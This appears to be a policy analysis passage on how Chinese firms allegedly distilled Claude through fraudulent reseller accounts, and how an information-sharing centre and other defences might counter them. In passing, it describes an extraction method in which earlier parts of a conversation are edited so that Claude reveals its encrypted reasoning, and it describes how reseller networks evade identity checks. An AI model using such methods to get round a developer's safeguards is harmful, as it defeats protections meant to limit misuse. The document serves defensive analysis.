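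According to a news story carried by WDEZ, Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their own customers' live conversations, some containing sensitive information, through Claude and trained on its answers. These prompts come from many people with unrelated problems, so they share no wording that members could compare. But the accounts that send them may share a payment card, which a centre could use.

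Resellers also mix distillation with ordinary requests, and Anthropic found one network that did this through more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If only one in twenty of each account's requests were for distillation, every account would look mostly ordinary. A centre might help to expose the whole network, but its members would struggle to tell which requests were for distillation.

People post some of Claude's answers on websites and in code repositories, and developers collect much of the public internet to train their models. A developer could therefore train on those answers without opening an account. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert attributes this to training on Claude's outputs. Training on public text could plausibly have the same effect, so the misidentification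 is weak evidence of an attack.

A developer can also copy a model that is itself a copy. CNAS points out that after one Chinese company has absorbed a US model's abilities, others can freely distil from that company's model. If the company has published the weights, they can do this on their own computers, and no US company will see the requests. A centre can prevent this only by stopping the original campaign, so it should give priority to protecting abilities that no Chinese model has yet.

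### How quickly distillers adapt

MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours. Such a switch can be as simple as changing the model name in the program that sends the requests. It could defeat a filter that Anthropic had tuned to the old version, but it would not change the payment cards, and MiniMax might well have kept the same prompts. A warning about a distiller's accounts or prompts should therefore stay useful longer than a warning about which model it is targeting.

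Alibaba's alleged campaign changed in a way that would have been harder to follow. In its June letter to US lawmakers, which Uren describes, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 26 per account per day. Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account per day. The two counts may cover different groups of accounts, but a rule based on the earlier pattern would have been a poor fit for the later one. The activity also continued into July, after the press had reported the accusation.

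Distillers adapt to technical defences too. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, so attackers commonly edit earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal it. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts on its developer service from changing the material that comes before the reasoning. Distillers with older accounts may still be able to use this method for a while.

If a campaign as large as Alibaba's reached a second company, a warning that took 24 hours would arrive after the distiller had collected a very large training set. Lambert assumes that an exchange in the earlier campaigns contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. At that length, Alibaba would have collected 30 to 75 billion tokens on its busiest day.

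### How much copying adds to a model

The value of stopping a campaign depends on how much the answers would have improved the copier's model. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the six accused companies' model development. Anthropic says, slightly more cautiously, that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from US models.

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, is more sceptical about how much distillation matters. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she said that it clearly helps Chinese companies but is unlikely to be the main reason they can follow US ones so closely. Distillation can speed up or replace parts of training, but it cannot be used to steal a whole model.

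Both sides use Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens for the February campaigns. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains the assumption behind it. Anthropic did not publish how long the exchanges were, so the true total could lie outside this range.

The table applies the same assumption to each company. It compares the results with the 20 billion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI used for supervised fine-tuning of its Olmo 3 model. In this stage of training, a model learns to imitate good answers.

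| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Compared with Olmo 3's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | Less than a fifth |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 1.7 to 4.3 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 6.5 to 16 times |

CNAS writes that even a three-way split of the total would exceed the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1 model "by orders of magnitude". Epoch AI, a research group, put that data at 6.4 billion tokens. An equal third of the total would be 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The actual split was very unequal, and DeepSeek's share was smaller than R1's fine-tuning set. Lambert expected that share to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. DeepSeek may have collected much more from other US models, or from Claude without Anthropic noticing.

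The number of tokens is a crude measure. Developers often use a strong model to clean and filter existing data, which consumes many tokens but yields few worth training on. Lambert also notes that researchers have often seen a model get worse after training on another model's answers.

Copied answers are less useful for reinforcement learning, which developers need for the best models. In this training, a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The model must generate these attempts itself, which takes most of the computing power, so Claude's answers cannot replace them. Claude can still grade another model's attempts, as DeepSeek allegedly had it do. CNAS thinks a capable grader is particularly valuable for hard tasks, such as judging whether a model has translated a whole codebase correctly. Lambert replies that DeepSeek's samples were too few to suggest more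 than a small experiment.

CNAS gives several reasons to think the effect is larger. It thinks well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not worthwhile. A researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai has criticised Chinese companies' "reliance on shortcuts". China also has fewer companies that sell expert training data, so developers there may get this data by distilling.

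These arguments show that Chinese companies expect to benefit, but not that the benefit is large, because grey-market access is so cheap that even a modest improvement could justify the cost. CNAS also cites limited measurements by Epoch AI, which found that distillation meaningfully improved publicly available models on specific benchmarks. This is good evidence that the technique works, but it does not show how much of the performance of Moonshot's Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen comes from distillation.

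The 2025 paper *Distillation Scaling Laws* shows that a student model can even outperform the teacher model it learns from. But the students in that work learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. Customers of Claude and GPT do not get those probabilities, so the result may not apply to distillation attacks.

Measuring the effect properly would mean training a Chinese model in two otherwise identical runs, one with the copied data and one without it. CNAS explains that outsiders have neither the starting model nor its developer's other training data, and that records of the copied answers are scattered across several US companies. The training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A centre could help with the scattered records by adding up what each campaign collected from all the centre's members.

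Comparing finished models does not settle the matter either. Chinese models come closer to US ones on software engineering tests than on abstract puzzles. This could be because coding skills are easier to distil, or because Chinese developers put more effort into skills they can sell.

China's progress has other explanations too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in a year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and describes how companies with less computing power can compete by using it more efficiently. Toner credits Chinese researchers with genuine innovation but also lists other kinds of theft. In 2023, for example, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how it develops its technology.

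*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives a Chinese response in the state-run Global Times. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that distillation is widely used and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. Distillation is widely used, but that does not answer the allegation that Alibaba used fraudulent accounts.

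On the public evidence, distillation looks more like one of several useful aids to Chinese AI development than its core. The agencies may have intelligence that supports their stronger claim, but publicly they base it on the campaigns' scale and sophistication, which don't show how much the models improved.

### What a successful block is worth

Blocking most of a campaign may still leave the distiller with enough data. If Anthropic had blocked 90 per cent of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, the remaining 1.3 million would have contained 13 to 33 billion tokens, roughly as much as Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. If it had blocked 99 per cent, MiniMax would still have had 1.3 to 3.3 billion tokens.

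Anthropic's estimate that its new defences cut harvesting by 90 to 99 per cent therefore covers very different outcomes. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, quotes Anthropic's equivalent figure that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Distillers who can get only a tenth of the answers will ask their most valuable questions first, so they probably lose less than nine-tenths of the benefit.

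A block also reduces the computing power available to a distiller. Lambert describes access to US models as an extra source of computing power for companies that cannot get enough chips. Without Claude's answers, MiniMax would have to generate training data on chips it could otherwise use for research.

Copying helps much more with some skills than others. Lambert thinks a company that has not built its own training process for a skill can make very large gains by quickly distilling it from the best model. Some of those skills are dangerous. Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled US models' cyber capabilities, and Meserole warns that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then publishes its model, anyone can use those abilities.

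A centre should therefore rank campaigns by the skill they target as well as by their size. A hundred thousand requests about finding flaws in software could be more urgent than ten million about customer service.

### Sharing compared with other defences

Limiting what a model reveals can protect even the conversations that resellers sell. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before it responds, so the logs contain less useful training data. A developer can do this without a centre, although it helps if companies tell each other about ways around the limits. But honest customers also see less of the reasoning, and a distiller can still copy the final answers.

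Developers can also check identities without a centre. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. But resellers use fake identity documents, and Uren reports that some agents travel to low-income countries to recruit real people for in-person checks. Stricter checks would make evasion more expensive for resellers, but would also put off honest customers. A centre's warnings would help a developer decide which accounts to check, so it could leave most customers alone.

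Sanctions depend more on shared information, because officials have to connect fraudulent accounts to a company or reseller. The evidence may be spread among Anthropic, OpenAI and a cloud provider. The government can collect some of it directly, as the agencies presumably did before they named six companies. But resellers can close and reopen under new names. CNAS wants US companies to look for new resellers that share servers, staff or payment channels with sanctioned ones, and a centre would be a natural place to compare those details.

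Better evidence would not guarantee action. CNAS proposes putting resellers on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, but the Commerce Department does not currently treat online access to a model as covered by the list, so listing a reseller might not stop US companies from giving it access to their models. CNAS wants an emergency executive order to close this gap. In June 2026 the administration held back from listing more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Uren doubts that it will risk the relationship over distillation.

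A company can bring a lawsuit using its own records, as Microsoft did in 2024. Other companies' records could strengthen a case by showing that the same people ran accounts elsewhere. Anthropic told lawmakers that Alibaba has a New York stock listing and US operations, which should make it easier to pursue than an anonymous reseller in Hong Kong. But if members expect their warnings to end up in court, their lawyers may want to approve each one, which would delay the warnings.

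Lambert thinks that fully preventing distillation is almost impossible and that restricting chip sales would do far more. Chip controls do not depend on a centre's information, and they affect every route to distillation, because training on a model's answers takes computing power however the distiller gets them. They are also a job for government, so they can go alongside information sharing without taking analysts away from it.

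Sharing competes more directly with other work inside AI companies. Toner warned senators against measures that target only distillation, such as those that take resources away from detecting Chinese use of AI for cyber attacks. Toner preferred measures that help against several threats, including sharing threat intelligence.

### Using the centre for other AI threats

The same people often already handle both distillation and other threats. Anthropic's threat intelligence team covers seven areas, including cyber operations, scams, biological misuse and distillation, according to its September 2026 report. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement also covers much more than distillation. A centre could therefore add cyber attacks without starting again, but it would have to change several of its rules.

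A criminal could use one Claude account to write malware for an attack on a hospital with only thirty requests. A search for thousands of similar prompts would find nothing. The useful indicators would be the malware's hash and the address of the server that controls it. Existing centres share these, and STIX can describe them.

The hospital also needs the warning, but it would not be a member of a centre for AI developers. The centre would need a way to reach it quickly, probably through CISA and the health sector's own ISAC. Asking the sender before passing anything to government makes sense for distillation, but it could take too long during an attack on a hospital, so members should agree in advance which details the centre may pass on.

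Members would also have to respond differently. The sender of a distillation warning can ask other members to wait before banning an account, but that option should not apply when people outside the companies are in danger.

Sharing information would be legally easier in some respects. The 2015 Act clearly covers malware and attacks on computer systems, and the Stored Communications Act lets providers share information with the government in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury.

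False positives would still be a problem, because security researchers ask for many of the same things as criminals. A warning that somebody may be a hacker could also do more harm than one about distillation. The centre should keep the two kinds of warning separate, with different standards of evidence and different limits on who sees them.

The centre would also need a rule for setting priorities. Members have a reason to put distillation first, because it costs them money, while the victims of a cyber attack are usually outsiders. The centre could require its analysts to deal with immediate threats to the public before anything else, and report its results for each threat separately.

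Once the distillation pilot has worked, it would be sensible to add cyber attacks first. Information about biological misuse should stay within a much smaller group, since someone could learn a dangerous method from a detailed warning about it.
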